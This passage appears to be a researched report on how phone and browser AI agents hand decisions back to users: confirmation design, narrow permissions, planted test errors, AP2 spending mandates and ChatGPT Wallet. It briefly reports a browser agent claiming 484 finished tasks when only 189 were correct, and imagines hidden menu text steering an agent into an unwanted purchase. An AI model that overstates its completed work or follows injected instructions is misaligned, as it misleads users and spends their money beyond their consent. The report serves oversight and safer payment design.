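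People also took twice as long as with the plain description and refused more correct requests. The rearranged version didn't help when the problem depended on several linked steps. People then approved seven of 30 wrong requests, the same number as with the log.

Software has to work out the consequence before showing it. The researchers' monitor, which tracks where each file came from, detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a separate test. A phone agent that works from screenshots has no comparable record of what happens inside the café's app, so it would have to rely more on what the screen shows.

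These results fit older research reviewed by Hossain and colleagues. In that research, few people read or understood app permission screens, and how well browser warnings worked depended heavily on their design.

### Offering a choice instead of a yes

A "yes" button lets the user approve an action without reading anything. If the agent offers two or three options instead, the user normally has to read them to choose. Morae, the browser agent that Peng and colleagues built for blind and low-vision people, offers a choice when several options fit a request.

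The idea came from a week-long field study in which four blind or low-vision people tried an ordinary browser agent. The agent reported finishing 484 tasks but had completed only 189 correctly. In 182 of the others, the request left a choice open and the agent made it without asking. For example, one user wanted the cheapest sparkling water, and the agent picked one of several flavours at the same price. Interviews about a sample of tasks showed that participants had been unaware of the alternatives in 95% of such situations.

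At each step, Morae's model checks whether several options match the request or a detail is missing. If so, it gathers the differences, such as flavours and ratings, and pauses. It then shows them as buttons or form fields that a screen reader can read aloud.

Ten blind and low-vision people compared Morae with Operator and TaxyAI, the agent Morae is based on. They used the agents to shop, edit calendar events and change documents.

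| | TaxyAI | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the user's preferences, average | 1.92 | 2.98 | 4.03 |
| Tasks completed, average | 2.60 | 3.90 | 5.50 |
| Time, average | 56 s | 87 s | 129 s |

Peng and colleagues also found that participants' choices varied much more with Morae, which suggests that people used the options instead of all accepting the first one. The extra time came mainly from the pauses, and one participant said they would be comfortable with fewer pauses.

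Morae's advantage may be smaller for people who can see the other drinks on the page, although Tang's sighted participants often didn't look at them either. Morae's study measured preferences, and none of its tasks tested whether people would refuse a harmful action. A choice can only help with errors that appear among the options, so comparing two drinks won't help a user notice that both are going to the wrong address.

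### Narrower permissions

Many approval requests have an "Always allow" button. In a survey before the experiment in *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026), 13 of 16 people said they use it simply to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully.

Li and colleagues replaced the general "Always allow" button with narrower ones. If an agent wants to search a folder, for example, the user can allow future searches in that folder only, and the agent must ask again before it searches anywhere else. The participants tried both versions on tasks with files, a command line and messages.

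People chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions when it was narrow, compared with 13.3% when it covered the whole tool. The narrow permissions let 41.9% of the agent's actions go ahead without a new request. Fifteen of the 16 people preferred the version with narrow permissions.

Li and colleagues don't report how often people refused a wrong request in either version, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone read more carefully. The narrower permission helps because a careless approval does less damage. If a user taps "Allow changes to the address on this order" without thinking, one coffee may go to the wrong address, but if they tap "Always allow address changes", next month's groceries may go there too.

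Letting users set rules in advance worked less well in Yan's study. A third group of 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them during the day. They approved 133 of the 199 overreaching requests they saw (66.8%), compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on everything.

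Part of the gap may exist because people who strongly objected to an action could choose "never" and wouldn't be asked about it. Even with those automatic refusals included, the group that wrote rules blocked only 97 of 245 overreaching actions (39.6%), compared with 59.6% in the group without rules. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later without random assignment, which weakens the comparison. One possible explanation is that people who have just written rules feel protected and relax.

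All three groups reported a strong sense of control, including the one that blocked the least. A phone maker therefore can't rely on users' impressions to tell whether its approval requests work.

### Planting known errors

A company can find out whether people are checking by occasionally showing them a request it knows is wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend these planted errors, which they call canaries, mainly for people who supervise agents at work. An employer could give someone who misses a canary a break or retraining.

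On a phone, the agent might show a confirmation for the coffee with a made-up delivery address. If the user approved it, the phone would display a message saying this was a test, then show the confirmation again with the correct address. The false address must never reach the café's app.

Mitchell and colleagues didn't test the idea. They warn that employers could use such monitoring for surveillance, and that a measure can lose its value once people work towards it. Phone users might learn to recognise the fakes, or get annoyed with an assistant that tries to trick them. Worse, a user who sees a real wrong address might assume it is another test and approve it to see what happens.

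Planted errors would also reveal little about any one person. If a user gets three confirmations a day and one in 50 is a test, that user sees a test about once every 17 days. But with thousands of consenting users, a phone maker could estimate how often people refuse a confirmation that contains an error, a figure that is missing for phone agents.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking how long people take to review a request. A very fast approval of a long request suggests that the user didn't read it, but a slow approval could just mean that the user was doing something else. Another suggestion is to have users state their own view before they see the agent's proposal. That would be too much work for a coffee, but it could suit an expensive flight, where the phone might first ask how much the user expects to pay.

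### A poor confirmation and a better one

Suppose the user has asked for last week's coffee to be delivered to the office, and the agent will pay once the user approves. At the checkout, the app offers a free month of delivery membership, which would remove today's $3 delivery fee and then cost $10 a month. A poor confirmation would be:

> The assistant wants to complete this step in the café's app.
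>
> [Allow] [Always allow] [Cancel]

The user can't find the mistake here even by reading every word, since the request leaves out the drink, the address, the price and the membership. "Always allow" might also cover every later purchase in the app. A better version would be:

> You asked: "Same coffee as last week, to the office."
>
> One small latte, same as last week
>
> To 40 Harbour Street, changed from 12 Mill Lane
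>
> Paid with your saved card
>
> [Pay $11, no membership]
>
> [Pay $8 today, join membership at $10 a month after the free month]
>
> [Change something] [Don't order]

The first line lets the user compare the order with the original request instead of relying on memory. The new address appears next to the old one because an agent is most likely to make a mistake in a detail that has changed. The two payment buttons make the membership a real choice, and neither is labeled just "yes". There is no line such as "Everything looks correct", which would give the user a reason to stop reading.

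The agent should take the address and prices in its summary from the final checkout page, not from its notes on what it meant to enter. If it typed "4" instead of "40", a summary based on its notes would show the right address even though the order was going to the wrong one. The phone could also show the relevant part of the checkout page under the summary, so the user can compare them. Gemini leaves the payment to the user, but it could show the same details just before the user takes over.

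The confirmation for the message to the driver is better when it shows the recipient and the whole text, such as "Please use the side entrance on Dock Road", with "Send", "Edit" and "Don't send" buttons. "Send message to driver?" is worse because it leaves out the text.

This wording follows from the experiments above, but nobody has tested it on a phone. A phone maker could do so by giving one group of volunteers the poor version and another the better one, with a wrong address or price in one request out of 20. To reliably detect an increase from 50% to 65% in the share of wrong requests refused, it would need about 170 wrong requests per version, or about 3,400 requests per version in total. It would need more if the same people answered many of them. It should also count how many correct requests people refuse, because a version that made people refuse correct and wrong requests alike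 would otherwise look like a success.

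## What handoffs cost and when advance permission can replace them

Each of the five stops on the coffee errand takes some of the user's attention, even if the agent stops correctly. The user has to leave what they were doing, work out why the agent stopped, check the screen and sometimes correct a mistake. If they miss the notification, the order stays unfinished.

The effort that handoffs require from the user is separate from how long the errand takes. An agent that is slower than the user can still save effort if the user can do something else while it works, but a fast agent saves none if the user has to watch it constantly.

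The few measurements of handoffs come from browser agents. Morae, the agent that pauses to offer choices, took more than twice as long per task as the agent it was built on. But that comparison covers total time, so it doesn't show how much of that time a user could have spent on something else.

### The coffee errand in seconds

The times below are invented for illustration, because reviewers of Gemini's phone agent have mostly described what it did rather than how much time it saved.

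Suppose the user, working by hand, needs 20 seconds to find the last order, 20 to log in, 25 to change the address, 25 to message the driver, and 15 to check the order and pay, for a total of 105 seconds.

With the agent, the request takes 10 seconds. The login still takes 20, because the user types the password. Answering the address question takes 5 seconds, and so does each of the two confirmations. Checking the final page takes 20, because the user hasn't seen the agent fill the cart. The total is 65 seconds, 40 fewer than ordering by hand. But the user also has to return to the task five times, and if each return takes more than 8 seconds, ordering by hand is quicker.

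More generally:

attention saved = H − (A + n × r + q × k)

H is the time the task takes by hand, A is the time the user spends on the request, answers and checks, n is the number of stops, and r is the time the user takes to return to the task at each stop. q is the chance that the order needs correcting, and k is the number of seconds a correction takes. The table shows the longest return time, r, at which the agent still saves attention.

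| Errand | By hand | Request, answers and checks | Longest return, no mistakes | Longest return, if one order in four needs a 60-second fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five stops | 105 s | 65 s | 8 s | 5 s |
| Three stops (already logged in, address in the request) | 85 s | 45 s | 13 s | 8 s |
| One stop (everything checked at payment) | 85 s | 40 s | 45 s | 30 s |

Picking up a phone and remembering what the agent was doing could easily take more than 8 seconds, but probably takes less than 45. Whether the agent is worth using for a small order can therefore depend on how many times it hands control back to the user.

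The assumed checking times are low. In Hossain and colleagues' study of office tasks, people took a median of 33 seconds with the clearest version of the request. If the single check took 33 seconds instead of 25, the longest worthwhile return would fall from 45 seconds to 37.

Handoffs also add elapsed time while the agent waits for the user. If the agent takes 30 actions at 5 seconds each, it works for two and a half minutes. If the user takes two minutes to notice each request, the order takes more than 12 minutes with five stops and about four and a half with one. The user may not mind the wait if they spend it reading, but the four extra stops delay the coffee by about eight minutes.

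An agent saves more time on larger orders, because it does more of the preparation while the number of handoffs stays the same. Suppose a grocery item takes 15 seconds to find by hand, 2 seconds to name in the request and 3 seconds to check. For 20 items, the agent saves the user 200 seconds. If the user needs 30 seconds to return to the task and 40 to replace two wrong items, they still save 130 seconds.

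Failed tasks can also count against a daily limit. PhoneArena's *A huge time-saving feature arrives on the Pixel 10 line* reported in March 2026 that free users could run five automations a day, while subscribers to Google's $249.99-a-month plan could run 120. A free user who stops a task and restarts it with a clearer request has presumably used two of the five.

### Singh's errands on the Pixel 10

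Singh's hands-on test for Android Authority shows how useful the final check can be. He first asked Gemini for a few Uber options to the airport and whether the prices were unusually high. Gemini went through the app much as he would have, then reported the price of a ride in each type of car and confirmed that there was no surge pricing. It didn't need to stop for payment because he had only asked for information.

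Singh then asked Gemini to add groceries to a cart in Blinkit and repeat an old coffee order in Zomato, two Indian delivery apps. Most of the trouble seems to have occurred here. According to 林's account, Gemini once put the whole old order back in the cart when Singh wanted only the coffee. It also swiped too far on the time-selection wheel and picked wrong products and substitutes he didn't want. Its choices suited him only after he told it to go by what he usually bought.

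Gemini left the payment to Singh and asked him to review the checkout page first. If it had paid without asking, it could have bought him the rest of the old order along with his coffee. Extra items are fairly easy to notice in a cart, but a substitute with a similar name is easier to miss, and a user can catch a wrong time only if the checkout page shows it.

The test is one person's account of a few errands, so it doesn't give an error rate. It also can't show how much attention Gemini saves when nobody is watching, because Singh was fascinated by the little window and watched it.

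### Does supervising defeat the purpose?

Android Authority had raised this objection before Google released the feature. It found a warning in a test version of Google's app that told users to supervise Gemini closely. Its article *Gemini gets one step closer to controlling other apps* called this seemingly counterproductive, since the feature is meant to handle routine tasks with little supervision. In March 2026, its article *Gemini wants to help you book a cab* made the same complaint but said caution was better than accidentally ordering 1,000 burritos.

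The critics are right that continuous supervision can take longer than doing the task by hand. In the example above, watching the agent takes 150 seconds, while ordering by hand takes 85. Yet Google's help page calls monitoring the most important way to protect against risk, and advises users to be extra watchful when a mistake could be a problem.

Checking the result once takes much less effort, and the agent can prepare the order unattended. In Android Central's *Holy crap! The Galaxy S26 Ultra just ordered dinner and tea*, the reviewer asked for a "Medicine Ball" tea from the nearest Starbucks, deliberately using the drink's unofficial name. Gemini, working in the background, found it under its official name, chose the store and size, and filled the cart, so the reviewer only had to press "confirm". Android Authority later defended the manual checkout as a chance to change or cancel the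 order.

Seconds are also a poor measure for people who find a phone hard to operate. The PhoneArena writer, who is disabled and has used the grocery service Instacart for nearly a decade, expected delegated shopping to be really useful but couldn't test it because their phone didn't support the feature.

A final check only helps with mistakes the user can still correct. If Gemini has already sent the driver a rude message, reviewing the checkout page can't undo it. That is a good reason to keep the confirmation for messages even when the other stops are combined.

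### Permission signed before the errand

With advance authorisation, the user sets limits before the task instead of approving the payment when it is made. The user might allow "one small latte from this café, up to $10, delivered to the office before ten". If the order fits these limits, the agent can pay while the user is in a meeting.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is a set of rules that lets sellers and payment companies check such a permission. More than 60 firms supported its launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two modes. In one, the user sees the finished cart and signs it, which amounts to a confirmation with a signature. In the other, the user signs limits and the agent completes the purchase alone.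 For the coffee, the second mode would work like this:

1. The agent writes the limits into two permissions, one for the purchase and one for the payment. AP2 calls them open mandates, because the cart doesn't exist yet. Both contain the agent's public key, which ties them to that agent, and should expire as soon as the task allows.
2. A "trusted surface" shows the user the limits and gets their signature. This screen must run on ordinary code, because a language model might describe the limits wrongly.
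3. The agent fills a cart, and the café sends back a signed checkout listing what it will sell and at what price.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that particular checkout. They include a hash, a short code calculated from the checkout's contents. If anyone changes the order, the hash no longer matches.
5. The company that holds the user's payment details, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment against the limits. If it fits, the company releases a restricted payment credential.
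6. The café checks the order against the limits, and its payment processor checks that the credential belongs to this checkout.
7. Signed receipts record whether each side accepted or rejected the mandates. The user can later use the mandates and receipts as evidence in a dispute.

The main advantage is that the wallet's code enforces the limit, rather than the agent. If hidden text on a menu persuaded the agent to order $40 of cake, the code would reject the payment because it exceeds $10, whereas a guard built from a language model might approve it.

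Besides limiting the amount, open mandates can name the allowed sellers and acceptable items, according to Eco, a payments company. AP2 also lets developers define new kinds of limit if they specify how to check them. A limit on the delivery address would be useful, because a $10 limit doesn't stop the café from sending an $8 coffee to the wrong place.

The agent must not use a single permission to buy several coffees, so AP2 forbids it from presenting another open mandate unless it has received a rejection for the previous one. But this rule relies on the agent to comply, and AP2 elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker. A wallet provider would be wise to keep its own record of the permissions it has already accepted.

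The limit can also affect the price. Version 0.1 of AP2 describes a shopper who wants a jacket in green and will pay up to 20% more for it. The seller's agent responds with a higher-priced offer. AP2 presents this as a benefit, since the shopper gets a jacket that was otherwise unavailable. A café that could read "up to $10" might likewise charge $10 for an $8 coffee. Version 0.2 partly addresses this by requiring the agent to share with each party only the parts of a mandate that party needs. If the price limit is in the payment mandate, the wallet can check it without showing it to the café.

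Advance permission doesn't always remove the handoff. In another example from version 0.1, the user authorises two concert tickets for up to $1,000, as close to the stage as possible. The seller finds three seating options that fit. It can sell the cheapest or require the user to come back and choose. The user's bank can also demand a further check, which brings the user back.

### ChatGPT Wallet and the card networks

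OpenAI kept user approval for every purchase when it launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026. The product works through dots, OpenAI's personal agents, and is initially for US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) says that every purchase gets a security check and that agents never get access to the user's card details.

*OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) describes how a purchase through ChatGPT Wallet works. The user adds a card once. When the agent is ready to buy, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. OpenAI keeps a record of what the user allowed. The card network then issues a payment token, a substitute card with its own number, security code and expiry date.

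This combines a confirmation with a protected step. It prevents the agent from paying through Wallet without the user, but the user can still approve the wrong drink. Unlike AP2's mandates, the token also works with existing checkouts, so a café doesn't have to add support for mandates before it can accept the token.

The retailer's website does have to let the agent in. OpenAI warns that some websites may block agents unintentionally and that fraud systems may decline or cancel legitimate purchases. Other websites block agents on purpose, and Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) names Delta, United Airlines and Amazon. A user can therefore complete the fingerprint check and still not get the goods. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay* reports OpenAI's warning that an approved payment doesn't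 necessarily mean the order was placed. The user should therefore look for the retailer's confirmation, which adds another check after the one at payment.

OpenAI expects users eventually to hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. The first release doesn't include these limits.

The card networks are moving in the same direction. ChatGPT Wallet is the first integration of American Express's own agent scheme, and cardholders still review and approve each purchase, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*. Mastercard has announced a feature for businesses. In Fortune's (2026) example, a coffee shop authorises an agent to buy web services and advertising for a campaign.

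Visa announced a partnership with OpenAI in June 2026. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that coding agents could eventually buy computing services within limits the user sets, though neither company knew exactly what the product would look like. Visa expects that most shopping purchases will at first need the user's approval through a notification.

Forestell, a Visa executive, described how agents might stop asking users to confirm each purchase. In his example, quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*, once the user has approved a thousand purchases, the agent asks whether it should "just not check".

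A thousand approvals would be good evidence of the agent's reliability only if the user had read each request. A user who checked every order carefully and found no mistakes could be 95% confident that the error rate for similar orders was below about 0.3%. A user who tapped "yes" without looking would learn only that no mistake was bad enough to notice later. At one coffee per working day, a thousand orders would also take about four years, and the company would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

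### Who pays for the wrong coffee

Google holds users responsible for Gemini's mistakes, but that doesn't settle whether the café should give a refund or the card issuer should reverse the charge.

Payment law is unclear on this too. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Trigger New Payments Regulatory Questions* points out that Regulation E, the US rules on correcting errors in electronic transfers, and the card networks' liability rules both rely on a person starting the payment. India's refund rule for unauthenticated payments wouldn't help a user who authenticated an order for the wrong drink.

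One way to think about the problem is through the common law of agency, which usually concerns human agents and lets them bind the person they act for as long as they stay within their authority. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) distinguishes express authority, such as an instruction to buy two tickets for a particular concert at up to $400 each, from implied authority, which leaves the agent some discretion. Its example of implied authority is a standing request to order the user's regular groceries every Sunday. Courts had not yet applied these principles to autonomous AI systems when the law firm wrote this in October 2025.

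An order for two lattes clearly exceeds permission to buy "one latte, up to $10". The limits of "Reorder my last coffee" are harder to judge. If the last order included a sandwich, as Singh's may have, and the agent bought both again, the café could argue that the agent did roughly what the user requested, and the user could reply that they only wanted the coffee.

A signed mandate gives the user and the seller better evidence in a dispute. Version 0.1 of AP2 gives the example of an agent that picks blue shoes instead of red. If the user approved the cart, their signature is on an order for blue shoes, which supports the seller. If the user was away and had signed a mandate for red shoes only, comparing that mandate with the cart shows that the agent exceeded its permission, which supports the user.

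AP2 offers these examples as a guide and lets each payment network set its own liability rules. The examples don't cover a likely case, in which the agent stays within the limits but buys something the user didn't want. If the user wanted oat milk but signed for "one latte", the record shows an authorised purchase. A vague limit can therefore leave the user worse off in a dispute, because the seller can cite the signature.

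With ChatGPT Wallet, users keep their card's existing protections for eligible disputes, such as a defective item. If a user approves a latte but meant to order tea, a correctly made latte isn't defective, so they would probably have to ask the café for a refund, since sellers still handle returns. The payment processor Worldpay considers it largely unresolved how sellers, card issuers and agent companies split losses beyond simple fraud. Worldpay has an interest in the subject because it sells services for detecting agents, but The Next Web also found no answer in Visa's June announcement.

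| Arrangement | Does the user approve each purchase? | Use on phones | Who bears the loss from a wrong purchase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini screen automation | Yes, by completing it in the app | In use in supported apps | The user, according to Google; a return or card dispute may still help |
| ChatGPT Wallet, including American Express's scheme | Yes, with a check such as a fingerprint | Limited US release; agents buy from websites | Existing card protections apply to eligible disputes |
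| Visa's agent payments | Usually, at first | Still being deployed in June 2026 | Unresolved |
| AP2, user present | Yes, by signing the cart | A specification, not a phone product | Depends on the network; the signed cart is evidence |
| AP2, user absent | No, the user signs limits beforehand | A specification, not a phone product | Depends on the network; the limits and the cart are evidence |

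### When a limit protects better than a tap

If Singh had signed a limit before each errand instead of reviewing the checkout page, the limit would have prevented some of his errors but not others.

| Gemini's mistake | Limit on price only | Limit on price, exact item and time | Careful look at checkout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the whole old order | Blocked if the total is too high | Blocked | Visible |
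| Chooses the wrong time | Allowed | Blocked if the seller's checkout includes the time | Visible if the page shows the time |
| Picks the wrong product | Blocked only if it costs too much | Blocked | Visible |
| Accepts an unwanted substitute | Blocked only if it costs too much | Blocked if the limit rules out substitutes | Visible if the user recognises it |

Careful checking by the user does well in the table, but users aren't always careful. In Yan's simulated errands, people who decided on every action refused about 60% of the requests that went too far. A limit enforced by code blocks every order that breaks it but misses wrong orders that stay within it. It stops more wrong orders than asking the user to confirm if the share that break the limit is larger than the share the user would refuse. If users refused 60% of wrong coffee orders, a price limit alone would probably stop fewer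 of them, because most wrong drinks cost about the same as the right one. Specifying the exact item, seller and address could make the limit the better protection.

For preventing large losses, though, a spending limit set in advance can work better than a confirmation tap. A $10 limit caps what the agent can spend under that permission, however distracted the user is, whereas someone who approves without reading can approve $400 as easily as $8. The limit has to cover total spending to work. Permission to spend $10 a day for a month puts $300 at risk, and small unwanted purchases are easy to overlook on a card statement.

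Limits suit repeated purchases that the user can describe exactly, such as the same coffee from the same café each morning. They also suit purchases that have to happen while the user is away, like concert tickets that go on sale during a meeting. They work badly when the user doesn't yet know what they want, or when circumstances change after they sign. For example, a colleague may already have bought the coffee, and a price limit wouldn't prevent the agent from buying it again.

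A phone maker could combine advance limits with confirmations. The agent could pay without asking when an order matches an exact, recent limit, and otherwise show the user the checkout page with the mismatch marked. If half of all wrong orders broke the limit and the user refused half of the rest, the combination would stop 75% of them, as long as the agent asked about every order. Asking only about mismatches would interrupt the user less but let through every wrong order that fits the limit. The 75% may also be too optimistic, because people in Yan's study who wrote rules beforehand later approved more overreaching requests than those who hadn't.

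When an agent taps through ordinary apps, someone other than the agent must also enforce the limit. If the café's app has a saved card, the agent can press "Reorder" and buy the coffee without showing anyone a mandate. To prevent this, the user would have to remove the saved card and give the agent only a restricted credential, or the café would have to check the mandate before accepting the order. Without either safeguard, a $10 limit is only an instruction that the agent may fail to follow, so returning the checkout page to the user is safer.
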